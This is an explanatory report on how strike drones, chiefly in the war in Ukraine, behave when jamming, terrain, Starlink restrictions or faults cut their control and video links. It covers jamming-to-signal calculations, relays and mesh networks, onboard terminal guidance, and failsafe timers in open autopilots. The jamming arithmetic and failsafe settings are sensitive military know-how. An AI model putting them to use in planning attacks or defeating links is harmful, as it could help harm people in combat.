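# What strike drones do when the control link is lost

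## The control link of a strike drone and what is lost with it

A strike drone is an uncrewed aircraft that attacks targets on the ground, either by releasing a weapon or by flying into the target with a warhead. An operator on the ground usually directs it. The operator's commands reach the drone over the control link, which may run by radio, by satellite or through an optical fibre that unspools behind the drone. Radio links often break in war because a hill or building blocks the signal, or because the enemy jams it by transmitting noise or false signals that prevent the receiver from picking out the real one. After the link breaks, the drone has only the instructions stored in it before launch.

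The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2023) defines a "lost link" as an interruption of control after which the aircraft "will perform a predictable or planned maneuver". For weapons, this report uses "link loss" to mean an interruption long enough for the drone to act on its stored instructions. Whether a weapon has a sensible plan for link loss depends a good deal on what kind of weapon it is.

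### Four kinds of strike drone

The small piloted attack drone has become an everyday weapon of the war in Ukraine. Soldiers call it an FPV (first-person view) drone because the pilot wears goggles that show the view from its forward camera. Jajcay (2025), who spent six months on a Ukrainian drone team, writes in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* that these drones have four propellers, measure 18 to 30 cm on a side, carry an explosive charge of up to 1.5 kg, and use about $500 of materiel per sortie. Most fly straight into the target and explode. The pilot may be up to 10 km away. By Jajcay's account, they can't really hover, fly slowly or linger over a target, which rules out some of the gentler responses to a lost link, such as hovering in place.

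A one-way attack drone carries its warhead into the target and is destroyed in the explosion. A loitering munition is a one-way attack drone that can also wait over an area before it attacks. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) places it between the missile and the reusable drone. It strikes only once, like a missile, but its crew can launch it without knowing exactly when or where it will strike, and can often call the strike off. Loitering munitions range from the American Switchblade 300, which a soldier carries on his back, to the much larger Harpy and Harop made by Israel Aerospace Industries. The Harpy, which dates from the 1980s, can stay in the air for nine hours looking for enemy radars.

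Long-range one-way attack drones fly hundreds of kilometres or more to strike depots, factories and power stations. Examples include Russia's Geran-2, built to the Iranian Shahed-136 design, and Ukraine's FP-1, which has a stated range of 1,600 km. In their basic form, these drones fly to coordinates the crew entered before launch, and nobody steers them on the way. But the distinction between them and piloted types has become less clear. *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (2026), from the defence news site TWZ, describes how Ukrainian units use modified, AI-enhanced one-way drones against trucks, fuel tankers and railway cars.

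Other armed aircraft are reusable, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, which fires missiles and flies home. Bode and Watts give an estimated cost of $32 million for some Reaper variants and probably near $50,000 for a Switchblade 300. Smaller reusable drones drop grenades or mortar shells at the front. The owner of a reusable aircraft wants it back, so the obvious response to a lost link is to fly it home. The crew of a one-way drone already expects to lose it, and its builders may find it more useful to have the drone finish the attack.

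### Three connections that fail separately

"The link" is a loose term, because a strike drone may depend on three connections, each of which can fail while the other two keep working. The control link carries commands up to the aircraft, the video link carries the camera picture down to the operator, and satellite navigation, such as GPS, gives the drone its position. On an FPV drone, the control and video links use separate parts. About a quarter of the drones that reached Jajcay's team had a fault that kept them on the ground, most often in the radio receiver for commands or the video transmitter.

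If only the control link fails, the operator may still receive clear live video but can no longer control the drone. How much the drone loses depends on how much of the flying the operator was doing. An FPV pilot steers by hand the whole way. In an interview that Bode and Watts quote, a marketing chief at AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, said that its operator only indicates what the camera should point at and the onboard computer flies the aircraft there. Such a drone can keep flying without the operator. The cheap FPV drones that Jajcay flew had no compass, satellite receiver or inertial navigation system (sensors that estimate position from the aircraft's own motion), so they could not navigate without the pilot.

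If only the video link fails, commands still reach the drone, but the pilot can't see where it is going. Schwennesen, in *Eyewitness to war*, reports from a visit to a Ukrainian drone workshop in January 2026 that Ukrainian control links had held up remarkably well against Russian jamming, while video remained a bottleneck. One engineer told him that the Russians weren't trying to take over the drone, only to fill the pilot's picture with "snow". A pilot who loses the picture can still climb and hope that it returns, or break off the attack. He might even continue by following spoken directions from the navigator sitting with him, who usually also has video from other reconnaissance drones, though hitting a doorway that way would take luck. A command to stop the attack would still work, but the operator can no longer see whether there is a reason to send it.

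Losing satellite navigation alone affects small piloted drones least. Schwennesen found that short-range FPV drones often lack it, since everybody at the front assumes that it won't work, and pilots fly by landmarks they know. Long-range drones are affected more because they have no pilot to correct them. They must estimate their position from their own movement, and the error grows with distance. Builders of larger drones therefore combine several imperfect remedies, including radio beacons on the ground and antennas that filter out false signals. A false signal can do more harm than no signal, because the drone then treats a wrong position as correct. If a drone's stored instructions for link loss rely on satellite positioning to get it home, it can't return when that position is missing or wrong.

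A fibre-optic link carries both the commands and the video, and neither jammers nor hills can block it. But the operator can lose control if the fibre snags on an obstacle, and the drone can't easily circle or double back. In an account published by the Pulitzer Center, a Ukrainian technician hands out special pencils for cleaning the optical connectors, because dirt on one can cut off control or the video feed.

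### One attack, from planning to impact

In a hypothetical attack, a small piloted drone is flying toward a truck parked beside a farmhouse when its control link fails, about 740 m and 26 s before impact. Both figures are assumptions and imply an average speed of about 28 m/s, or roughly 100 km/h.

The attack begins when somebody reports a truck, a commander asks for a strike, and the crew prepares a drone. In good conditions, Jajcay's team needed about 15 minutes from request to impact. Before launch, the operator sees maps and other drones' pictures, and can still decide anything, including not to fly. This is also when the drone gets its failsafe, the stored response to a fault such as link loss. Civil procedures can be detailed. Under the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, part of its orders to air traffic controllers, a lost-link procedure should include a route, points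 to circle, altitudes, and places to end the flight deliberately if recovery isn't feasible.

During the search after launch, the FPV pilot sees only what is in front of the camera, and the navigator talks him towards the truck. The pilot can turn, climb, look elsewhere or give up. A Harop does more of this work itself, flying to a holding area and circling there until the operator sends it towards a possible target.

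Target selection is choosing the particular object or group to attack. Here the pilot looks at the truck, perhaps checks with the navigator that it's the right one, and decides. Some weapons leave this step to software. The person who launches a Harpy decides to destroy any enemy radar within a general area, and the Harpy's seeker selects which one. Most Ukrainian drones don't yet work this way, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It reports that AI helps recognise and track targets, but the systems typically don't find, select and engage them entirely on their own.

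On a drone with the right software, the operator can then lock the target by marking it in the camera picture, and the software follows it from frame to frame. The lock allows terminal guidance, in which the drone steers itself to the target during the last part of the flight. The operator watches and can still intervene as long as the control link holds. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* cites a Le Monde report that one such system, the Ukrainian TFL-1, takes over for the final 400 to 500 m and works even if the operator loses control. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, Russian developers say that operators determine the target for their Tyuvik drone, which then strikes it autonomously.

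Videos of successful strikes don't always show whether the drone was locked onto its target or its autopilot was only holding a heading. TWZ's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way Into Ukraine’s FPV Drones*, an early look at the technology, made this point about two Ukrainian clips that a blogger had presented as nearly independent attacks. The targets were stationary, so a drone that only kept its last heading could have hit them. A drone that followed a locked object could potentially hit a moving vehicle too.

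As the drone dives, the truck fills more of the picture. An FPV pilot corrects the course by hand, so small delays matter. Schwennesen cites 20 versus 100 milliseconds of video delay as the sort of difference that decides a strike. At the assumed 28 m/s, the drone travels about 0.6 m in 20 milliseconds and 2.8 m in 100. The radio link is also at its worst during the dive, because the ground and the objects on it start to block the signal.

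The operator's remaining power is to abort an attack already under way. An FPV pilot does this by pulling up, if the drone still has enough height and battery. Some loitering munitions have a built-in abort function. The Switchblade's operator sees the attack through its camera and, according to Popular Science's *Everything to know about Switchblades, the attack drones the US gave Ukraine*, can call off the strike if the situation changes. The Harop's makers advertise that its operator can abort and then attack again with the same munition.

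In the hypothetical attack, the operator loses this power with 26 s to go. A person walking from the farmhouse at an ordinary pace covers about 36 m in that time, easily enough to reach the truck. The operator may see this happen if the video link is still up.

The video ends at impact whether or not the attack worked, so another drone has to show the result. In 43 percent of the sorties that Jajcay's team flew, the drone hit the intended target and exploded properly. In about 10 percent, the drone hit but the warhead failed to explode.

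### When nobody has stored an instruction

Even if the designer programs no response to a lost link, the drone's design determines what happens, because the motors need a continuous signal. If the electronics drop that signal to zero, the propellers stop and the drone falls. If the stabilising software keeps running but nothing steers, the drone drifts with the wind. If the receiver keeps putting out the last signal it got, the drone repeats its last command, so a turning drone keeps turning and a diving drone keeps diving. An observer on the ground can't tell a drone that fell because it had no instructions from one whose failsafe cut the motors, and the charge lands in the same place either way.

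Jajcay saw drones fall out of the sky when his own side switched on its jammers without warning. He also describes pilots who, expecting to lose the signal near the ground, flew the drone higher, pointed it at the target and hoped that inertia would carry it there. This was considerably less precise against anything as small as a window.

Expensive drones can also fly off course when the link is lost. On 13 September 2009 controllers in the United States lost contact with an armed Reaper over Afghanistan, and it headed for the border with Tajikistan. *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2010) reports that repeated attempts to regain control failed and that an F-15E fighter fired a missile at it as a last resort. The wreck hit a mountainside, and the U.S. Air Force's statement, *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, mentions no reports of civilian injuries. The statement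 gives no cause, so it is unclear whether the aircraft lacked instructions for a lost link or failed to carry them out.

A deliberate failsafe can take several forms:

- The drone hovers where it is until the link comes back or the battery runs down.
- It returns towards its launch point or some other safe place.
- It lands, wherever it happens to be.
- It destroys itself, so that the enemy can't recover it.
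- It holds course to a target that the operator locked before the link failed.
- It flies to a preset point, meaning coordinates that the crew entered before launch, and attacks there.
- It carries out an area search, flying over a defined area while software looks for objects of a given type and may choose one to attack.

Hovering, returning and landing break off the attack, at least for the moment. A drone that holds its course, flies to a preset point or searches an area may still kill somebody, based on decisions people made earlier. Bode and Watts list four points at which a Harop's operator can exercise control: choosing the area, redirecting the munition in flight, inspecting the target before approving the attack, and calling the attack off. They take this largely from the manufacturer's description and caution that outsiders can't verify how crews actually use the weapon. By that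 description, only choosing the area is possible without a working control link, because the crew can do it before launch. So if the link is lost when the drone is 740 m from the truck and 26 s from impact, both still assumed figures, what happens next depends on what the operator had already done and what somebody had stored in the drone beforehand.

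## How jamming makes link loss the normal case

The 740 m and 26 s assumed for the attack on the truck come from a short calculation of radio power. Engineers measure the effect of jamming by the jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S), which is the jamming power that reaches the drone's receiver divided by the power of the operator's signal there. Above some value of J/S, the commands become unreadable and the control link fails.

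### The ratio at the drone's receiver

In free space, with nothing but air between the antennas, the power that reaches a receiver falls with the square of the distance. At twice the distance, a quarter of it arrives. With a jammer and an operator both transmitting towards the drone, the ratio is

J/S = (Pj Gj / Ps Gs) × (ds / dj)²

Pj is the jammer's transmitter power, and Gj is its antenna gain, which measures how strongly the antenna concentrates power in the drone's direction. Ps and Gs are the same quantities for the operator's transmitter. The drone is a distance ds from the operator and dj from the jammer. The gain of the drone's own antenna cancels out if it receives equally well from both directions.

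If the jammer stands beside the target, every metre the drone flies towards it makes dj smaller and ds larger, and both changes raise the ratio. The reverse happens when an aircraft jams a radar. *Reading — Electromagnetic Attack*, course material from the US Air Force Academy, explains that the aircraft loses its advantage as it gets closer, because the radar's signal makes a round trip and its echo strengthens faster than the jamming. A drone's commands travel only one way, and they get weaker as the drone flies on.

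For the hypothetical attack, assume that the operator is 10 km from the truck and transmits 1 W through an antenna with a gain of 12 decibels (dB), while a 10 W jammer beside the truck uses an antenna with no gain. A gain of 12 dB makes the operator's signal toward the drone about 16 times as strong, equivalent to transmitting 16 W with no gain. When the drone is halfway to the truck, the jamming it receives is 0.63 times as strong as the signal. At 2 km from the truck the jamming is ten times as strong as the signal, and at 1 km it is about 50 times as strong.

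Assume also that the receiver can still decode commands when the jamming is up to 100 times (20 dB) stronger than the control signal. The jamming reaches that level when the drone is 12.6 times as far from the operator as from the jammer. If the operator is 10 km from the truck, that point is about 740 m from the truck, and at the assumed 28 m/s the drone would hit 26 s later.

The result moves a good deal when one assumption changes:

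| Change to the example (all values assumed) | Distance at which the link fails | Time to impact at 28 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 740 m | 26 s |
| Jammer transmits 100 W | 2.0 km | 72 s |
| Jammer spreads 10 W over ten times the link's band | 245 m | 9 s |
| Operator is 5 km from the target | 370 m | 13 s |

Moving the operator closer to the drone helps against jamming, as Warrington (2022), in *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*, shows for radios on the ground. In his example, two radios stand 3 km apart, and a jammer 4 km from one of them delivers twice the power of the wanted signal. The radios would have to move to 2.5 km apart for the wanted signal to match the jammer's. But a drone pilot who moves closer comes within reach of enemy drones and artillery. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a paper for the British think tank RUSI, reports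 that attacks on pilots there have pushed them further from the front.

The model leaves out many of the complications of a real battlefield. Near the ground, reflected radio waves partly cancel the direct signal, so Warrington uses a formula in which received power falls with the fourth power of distance. If both signals in the truck example followed this formula and the two transmitting antennas were at equal height, the link would fail about 2.2 km out. The drone's antenna also receives poorly from some directions, and a dive may turn one of them towards the operator. There may be several jammers, or one that stands well away from the truck. Some of the jamming may come from the drone's own side. Watling writes that troops have to coordinate their jammers down to platoon level, and that heavy jamming during a Ukrainian assault makes it hard for Ukrainian crews to use FPV drones. The 740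 m figure is therefore an illustration rather than an estimate of typical range.

### Hills, trees and the horizon

A diving drone can lose its control link even without a jammer, because it drops below the height that kept a clear line of sight between the two antennas.

At 10 km, the curve of the Earth hardly matters. Over perfectly flat ground, with the operator's antenna 2 m up, the drone would drop below the horizon only in its last metre of descent. To stay above the horizon, it would have to fly higher than about 70 m at 40 km and about 520 m at 100 km, even allowing for the atmosphere bending radio waves slightly downwards. A radio-controlled drone that strikes far behind the front will therefore lose a direct link well before it reaches the ground.

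At shorter range, trees and buildings can block the signal. Suppose a row of trees 12 m high stands 100 m in front of the truck, on the operator's side. A drone diving at 30 degrees drops below treetop height only in the last 24 m, less than a second before impact. If the drone skims the trees and descends behind them, they block the signal for about the last 100 m, or 3.6 s at the assumed speed.

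The trees also make jamming more effective, because they weaken the operator's signal but not the signal from a jammer parked next to the truck. If they weaken the operator's signal by 10 dB, J/S rises tenfold, and the link in the example would fail at 2.0 km, the same distance as against the 100 W jammer.

### Why the picture may go earlier or later

The control link's receiver is on the drone, and the video link's receiver is beside the operator. A jammer at the target is close to the drone and 10 km from the operator, so it interferes with the control link much more than the video link.

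This example also assumes that the drone sends its video with 1 W through a plain antenna. Over the second half of the flight, the jamming-to-signal ratio at the operator's receiver rises from 4 dB to 10 dB and stops there, because the drone gets no further from the operator than the jammer is. At the drone's receiver, the ratio climbs from below zero to 20 dB at 740 m and keeps climbing. The video should therefore outlast the commands if noise tolerance is similar, but video needs far more data per second than stick commands, and a link that carries more data usually tolerates less noise. If the video link fails at 8 dB, it fails before the command link.

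A jammer close to the operator's position, or high enough to have a clear line to it, can block the video while the drone still receives every command. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) reported in October 2025 that Russia had fitted most of its Supercam reconnaissance drones with receivers that detect an approaching interceptor drone, and that the equipment also jams the interceptor's video. If the video and command links use different frequencies, a jammer that covers only one does not affect the other.

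### What the loss figures count

Published figures on drone losses rarely separate a broken link from a missed target, a dud warhead or a drone that soldiers shot down.

The best counts come from units' own records. Jajcay reports a 43 percent success rate for one team over six months, and the remaining 57 percent combines all types of failure. Watling reviewed statistics that the Ukrainian armed forces compiled during 2025 and found that most FPV kills happened within 3 km of Ukraine's forward positions, on either side. He attributes this to the pilots' retreat from the front. This finding shows where attacks succeeded but does not measure how many drones lost contact on the way.

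Other numbers are estimates by people with a view of the matter:

- A Russian counter-drone unit claimed that 90 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones near Bakhmut failed to reach their targets, according to EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks*. The unit credited jamming but also named distance and terrain. Its job was to stop those drones, so it had every reason to put the figure high.
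- Ukrainian officers told RUSI researchers that about 10 percent of long-range drones reach well-defended targets, as Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports. Air defences account for an unknown part of the rest, and many such drones have no operator to lose.
- In March 2025 CSIS put the success rate of attacks at 10 to 20 percent with manual control and 70 to 80 percent with autonomous navigation.

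The CSIS estimate is the most widely repeated, but Breaking Defense (2025), which reported it on the day of publication, and the outlets that followed added no evidence. CSIS attributes the improvement to the drone's reduced need for both a stable link and a skilled pilot, so link loss can't account for the whole gap of some 60 percentage points. It also notes that precision isn't very high, since Ukrainian forces expect such drones to strike within a reasonable radius of a point. In Watling's interviews five months later, however, an experienced Ukrainian drone officer said his pilots would never use a software lock while they still had video, because it made them much less effective against most targets.

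The figures suggest that most piloted attack drones fail and that jamming is a major reason, but they don't provide a percentage for link loss.

### Ways to keep a link

The operator's radio can change frequency many times a second. This works well against a jammer that puts all its power on one narrow band, because the link moves to other frequencies. USAFA describes the counter to this hopping, called barrage jamming, which covers the whole band at once. Hopping doesn't help against it, but spreading the same power over ten times the bandwidth leaves roughly a tenth as much in any one channel. A jammer can also sweep a strong narrow signal across the band and hit each channel part of the time.

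A drone that transmits data back to its operator may give away the frequency it uses. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drone Disables Russian Molniya Strike UAV with Electronic Warfare* (2025) describes footage in which a Russian Molniya-2, a cheap fixed-wing strike drone, loses control and crashes as a Ukrainian drone flies up to it. The Ukrainian drone probably carried a small jammer tuned to the Molniya's signal, though the video can't prove it. A small jammer could be enough at that range. By the formula, with the operator of the example 10 km away, a tenth of a watt at a distance of 20 m gives a J/S of 32 dB, well above the assumed tolerance of 20 dB.

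Another remedy is a relay drone that flies between the operator and the target and retransmits the commands. Its height gives it a line of sight over trees and hills, and it shortens ds. If a relay with the operator's transmitter and antenna hovered 2 km from the truck, the link in the example would hold until about 150 m, or 5 s, before impact. A real relay would probably carry weaker equipment. ISW cites a Russian company's claim that one of its FPV drones hit a target 38 km away with a relay's help, and the Ukrainian radio expert Serhii Beskrestnov saw Russian crews use relays increasingly often during 2025. However, the enemy can jam the relay's receiver, and its battery limits how long it can fly. If the relay fails, every drone that depends on it loses its link at once.

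A mesh network extends the idea by having each drone or ground station pass on signals for the others and finding a new path when one member drops out. United24 Media's *Guided Shahed Makes Its First Kill Attempt* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Beskrestnov published a video of a Russian Geran-type drone that an operator steered live at a Ukrainian air-defence vehicle in the Chernihiv region. The crew survived. A Telegram channel linked to Ukraine's General Staff said the drone used a mesh network, so Ukrainian jammers now had to cover the mesh frequencies as well as satellite signals. A mesh network needs enough members within range of one another, which is hard to arrange hundreds of kilometres inside enemy territory. Some Ukrainian analysts suspect that agents place hidden relay stations on the ground, but they haven't shown it.

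Control over optical fibre can't be jammed because it uses no radio signal, but it hasn't become the usual method. The cable can snag, and it adds weight. When Russia began fitting fibre to Molniya drones, Beskrestnov noted that the cable would reduce both their range and the size of their warheads; Russian bloggers gave their range as anywhere from 20 to 40 km. A Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv described Russian units that still flew mostly radio-controlled FPV drones in autumn 2025 because they lacked operators trained to use fibre. Ukraine's short-range drones are also mostly radio-controlled, with some on fibre, according to Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, from late November 2026.

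### The fight over Starlink in 2026

A satellite link reaches over hills and past the horizon. Russia tested a drone that used Yamal-601, a satellite in geostationary orbit about 36,000 km up, but Beskrestnov pointed out that the long path delays the signal and the antennas are too large and heavy for drones. SpaceX's Starlink satellites fly a few hundred kilometres up and work with small terminals. Hunder (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Russia tries to jam Musk's Starlink systems to counter Ukrainian drones*, that by mid-2026 Ukraine used Starlink for most of its "mid-strike" missions, which hit targets dozens of kilometres behind the front. Soldiers had regarded Starlink as largely immune to jamming.

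Russia answered with a jammer called Volna Kupol Garant. Beskrestnov, who also advises Ukraine's defence ministry, told Reuters that one system could destabilise Starlink over about 20 square km and that Ukraine had found about ten. *Russia’s Starlink Killer Leaves Ukraine Fighting Blind* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, describes dishes that transmit between 14 and 14.5 GHz, a band divided into eight channels. The satellites receive in this band, and the jamming is meant to stop them from picking up signals from the terminals below.

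The receiver under attack is now in orbit, about equally far from the jammer and the drone's terminal. The distances in the formula therefore cancel, so the jammer gains nothing as the drone approaches and depends on transmitter power and antenna gain alone. That fits the hardware, a set of dishes on six trailers for which Beskrestnov estimated a price of $1.5 million, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s newest drones don’t need Starlink*. Because the target is the satellite's receiver, the jamming first disrupts what the drone sends, including its video. Commands come down in another band, but an internet connection needs replies from both ends, so the operator would probably lose both video and control.

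Systems that radiate so much power are easy to find. Ukraine's 422nd Unmanned Systems Regiment took part in strikes on two of them, and a crew commander told Reuters that its Starlink drones flew without trouble as soon as one was gone. Reuters couldn't independently verify the Russian tactics. Sputnik's expert claims that Russia can block Starlink wherever it needs to, which seems inconsistent with ten systems that cover 20 square km each. But Elon Musk, who owns SpaceX, was wrong when he wrote in October that Starlink "cannot be jammed or blown up". Cybernews' *Here’s how Starlink disruptions harmed Ukraine’s defenses* (2026) quotes the remark in an article about the provider cutting the link, not about jamming.

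In early 2026, Russia mounted Starlink terminals on its own drones. At Ukraine's request, SpaceX then made every terminal in the country lose its connection above 72 km/h, according to *Starlink* (2026) in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. From February, a Ukrainian terminal could work on the move only if it was on an approved list and used Starshield, the military version of the service. On the night of 14 October, Starshield terminals began to lose their connection above 160 km/h. One soldier's unit first blamed the weather, and other units lost drones worth millions of dollars before anybody understood the cause.

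Musk first blamed the Pentagon for the restriction, then said he had ordered it himself because Ukraine was using Starlink for lethal strikes. Bulgaria's Сега reports in *Мъск пак ограничи Starshield за Украйна* (2026) that, according to Ukraine's defence ministry, the connection was again stable above 400 km/h by 24 October. UNN's *Ukraine again records Starshield speed restrictions* quotes President Zelensky as saying on 12 November that the cap had returned along the whole front and over occupied territory. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) cites Zelensky's account that SpaceX denied any restriction and spoke of a technical issue. Mint reported that the limit was still in place in late November and that Ukrainian units were losing many more mid-range drones to connection failures or Russian fire than before, but it gave no count. The only figure for the October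 cap is for interceptors. ISW calculated that Ukraine's success rate against Russian jet-powered drones fell from 77 to about 74 percent.

A speed cap on a satellite service can also cut the control link. The hypothetical drone, at an assumed speed of about 100 km/h, would keep a Starshield connection but lose an ordinary Starlink one. A faster drone may exceed the limit as it dives, and the operator then can't tell it to slow down. Neither service works over Russia, so crews need other methods there from the start.

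### Does onboard guidance make a drone immune?

*Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, states that AI guidance removes the need for a link between drone and operator and so makes the drone "immune to EW [electronic warfare] jamming". Earlier, it claims only that such drones are much more resistant to jamming. Euromaidan Press likewise calls them practically unjammable, then concedes that jamming them is very hard but possible. The weaker claim is more accurate, because the drone's need for signals depends on the stage of the attack.

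According to Watling, unpiloted one-way attack drones find their way to the target area by combining satellite navigation, inertial sensors, and comparison of the ground below with stored data or earlier pictures. Jammers can block satellite navigation without affecting the other methods. Some drones home in on the target's radio emissions, and an enemy can defeat those drones by switching off the transmitter.

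A person usually still has to select the target, and needs both the video link and the control link to do so. The Hornet, an American-designed drone that Ukraine uses against Russian supply lines, can spot targets by itself, but its operator approves them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) finds no fielded drone that does the whole job alone, though Russia's V2U comes closest. A jammer that breaks the link before the operator approves a target can still prevent the attack, unless someone has authorised the drone to choose its own target.

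Once the drone has a lock, it needs no radio signal to keep following the object. Onboard guidance typically covers the last 100 to 1,000 m, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, and how much it helps against jamming depends on where in that range the drone locks on. CSIS reported in 2025 that the distance at which software recognises a target had grown from 300 m to an average of 1 km in combat. In the truck example, where the link is assumed to fail at 740 m, recognition at 300 m comes too late for the operator to confirm the target. Recognition at 1 km leaves the operator 260 m, or about 9 s, to do so. The 100 W jammer breaks the link at 2.0 km, before even the improved software can recognise the target.

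After the lock, jamming still takes away the operator's abort. What becomes immune is the steering.

### Where link loss is normal

The crew of a radio-controlled FPV drone can reasonably expect the link to hold for most of the flight out if the route avoids known jammers and their own side keeps its jammers off. They should expect to lose it over the last kilometre towards a target with a working jammer. Without a jammer, they may still lose it when the drone passes behind the last trees, though often too late to matter. A fibre-optic drone's cable, by contrast, can snag anywhere along the way.

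Jamming interrupts the satellite links of mid-range drones in patches. Sputnik describes one Volna system as covering a rectangle of 4 by 5 km. A drone at 160 km/h would cross the longer side in under two minutes and might reconnect beyond it. If the target lies inside the rectangle, as it will when the jammer guards a depot, the operator loses contact during the final approach, the most important part of the flight. A satellite provider can also cut links along the whole front in one night by restricting service. The evidence from Ukraine is of little use for understanding large reusable aircraft such as the Reaper.

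Long-range drones in their basic form fly without contact with an operator. Russia has begun to add cameras and radio modems to some of its Gerans so that an operator can steer them at moving targets, which means those drones can lose their control link.

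## How a drone detects link loss and selects a response

A drone's autopilot, the onboard software that stabilises and steers it, detects link loss when signals from the operator stop arriving. It can't tell whether a jammer or a hill is blocking them. A timer then starts, and if the signals don't resume before it expires, the autopilot checks the drone's condition and starts the stored response. Another rule determines what the drone does if the link returns.

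Makers of strike drones usually publish little about how their drones detect link loss and select a response. The manuals for ArduPilot and PX4, two free autopilots for civil drones, describe this process in detail, and a strike drone needs much the same steps. The manuals don't cover warheads or locked targets, so part of what follows is inference.

### Regular signals and a timer

An autopilot can monitor two kinds of signal. The pilot's transmitter sends a steady stream of stick positions. A ground station, usually a computer that displays the flight and sends new orders, sends short "heartbeat" messages to show that it is still connected. Under MAVLink's *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol*, part of a message format that both autopilots use, a radio link typically carries one heartbeat a second, and a system counts as disconnected after four or five fail to arrive. ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe*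 gives a default timeout of five seconds for multi-rotor drones. The timer stays inactive if no ground station has ever connected.

The autopilot can't detect why the signals stopped. ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe* lists triggers that include the pilot switching off the transmitter, the drone flying out of range and a wire breaking on board, all of which lead to the same response. The pilot of a camera drone can therefore send the drone home by switching off the transmitter. If the stored response is to finish an attack, switching off the transmitter only removes the operator's chance to abort.

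A receiver can also keep sending signals to the autopilot after the operator has lost control. Some cheap receivers repeat the last stick positions, and ArduPilot warns that the autopilot cannot then detect the loss. Betaflight's *Failsafe*, from the manual of a free autopilot for small piloted drones, advises against receivers that send their own preset values, because the data look normal and trigger neither the autopilot's failsafe nor its on-screen warning.

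The operator's program on the ground may freeze while another part of the software keeps sending heartbeats. *Heartbeat Watchdog*, from the MAVSDK toolkit for writing drone-control programs, describes an optional safeguard that stops the heartbeats unless the program keeps confirming that it is running. Even with this safeguard, a heartbeat doesn't prove that anyone is watching the screen.

The autopilot can also declare a loss while commands still arrive. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* describes an option that makes an aircraft react when its radio reports that the ground station is no longer receiving its signal. A jammer close to the operator could cause this, and the aircraft would turn for home even though it could still receive every command.

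### False alarms and late reactions

Most interruptions end by themselves. Suppose that the control link fades 120 times in a ten-minute flight and that the fades last 0.5 s on average. Suppose also that their lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which short fades are common and long ones rare. A timer of T seconds then expires during

120 × e^(−T/0.5)

fades per flight. Each is a false alarm, because the link was about to return anyway. A longer timer produces fewer of them, but the drone flies further before it reacts to a real loss.

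| Timer | False alarms per flight (assumed fades) | Distance flown before reacting (assumed 28 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 44 | 14 m |
| 1 s | 16 | 28 m |
| 1.5 s | 6 | 42 m |
| 3 s | 0.3 | 84 m |
| 5 s | 0.005 | 140 m |

An average of 0.3 false alarms per flight means that about one flight in four has at least one. Each extra second on the timer cuts the number of false alarms by a factor of seven, but the drone flies another 28 m before it responds. The result depends heavily on how long the fades last. If they lasted 1 s on average, the three-second timer would give six false alarms per flight instead of 0.3. Real fades also come in clusters, for example when a drone flies along a broken row of trees, so a timer that works well on a test range may work badly at the front.

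How much a false alarm matters depends on the response. With an exponential distribution, a fade that outlasts the timer lasts another 0.5 s on average. A drone that hovers loses very little in that time, but one that stops its motors falls. If the drone responds by finishing the attack alone, it may exclude an operator who would have regained control half a second later.

PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes two delays that ease the trade-off. The drone keeps flying on the last known stick position during the first delay, so that delay has to be short. The drone then holds its position for a second delay, which can be longer, and returns or lands only if the link is still down when that delay ends. This works for an aircraft that can stop in the air or circle safely. An FPV drone in a dive can do neither, and a drone that hovers near the front is easy to shoot down.

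Betaflight acts much faster. By default it holds the last commands for 0.3 s, then centres the sticks and cuts the throttle. If no good signal arrives within 1.5 s of the last one, it stops the motors and the drone drops. With the assumed fades, that would happen within the first few minutes of most flights. The default makes sense for its intended users, who race drones or fly them in parks.

In the attack on the truck, where the link is assumed to fail 740 m and 26 s before impact, it hardly matters whether the timer is set to one second or three. The drone reacts 712 m or 656 m from the truck, with at least 23 s left. The setting matters more if the drone loses the link behind the trees, 3.6 s before impact in the earlier example (also assumed). A three-second timer would then expire about 17 m from the truck, and a five-second timer wouldn't expire before impact.

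### The drone's condition and the stored response

The effect of jamming can depend on a drone's flight mode, even if the drone has no failsafe. Mekdad, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Jamming and Hijacking Attacks for Micro Aerial Drones*, jammed a Crazyflie 2.1, a palm-sized quadcopter that received its commands by radio from a laptop. They identified its radio channel and broadcast continuous noise on that channel, both while a person flew the drone and while a script on the laptop flew it, a mode they call autonomous.

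The drone crashed in the autonomous mode. In the manual mode it stayed stable in the air, holding its last command until it received a new one. The researchers attribute the crash to the lack of a safe mode. They tested only one small model, so the result doesn't show how other drones behave under jamming. It does show that an "autonomous" drone can be one controlled by a computer on the ground instead of a pilot, which makes it just as dependent on the link.

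An autopilot with a failsafe checks the flight mode and several other conditions before it acts. One is whether the drone is "armed", which in these manuals means that the motors are enabled, not that it carries a live warhead. ArduPilot does nothing if a multi-rotor drone is disarmed, and switches the motors off if it is armed but has landed. If the user has allowed it, a drone that is already landing or flying a programmed mission can continue. Otherwise, the drone ignores the loss, brakes, lands, flies home or retraces its route, depending on the user's choice. Planes running ArduPilot normally circle first, because changing heading may restore the signal, and fly home if the loss persists. They can also glide down or open a parachute.

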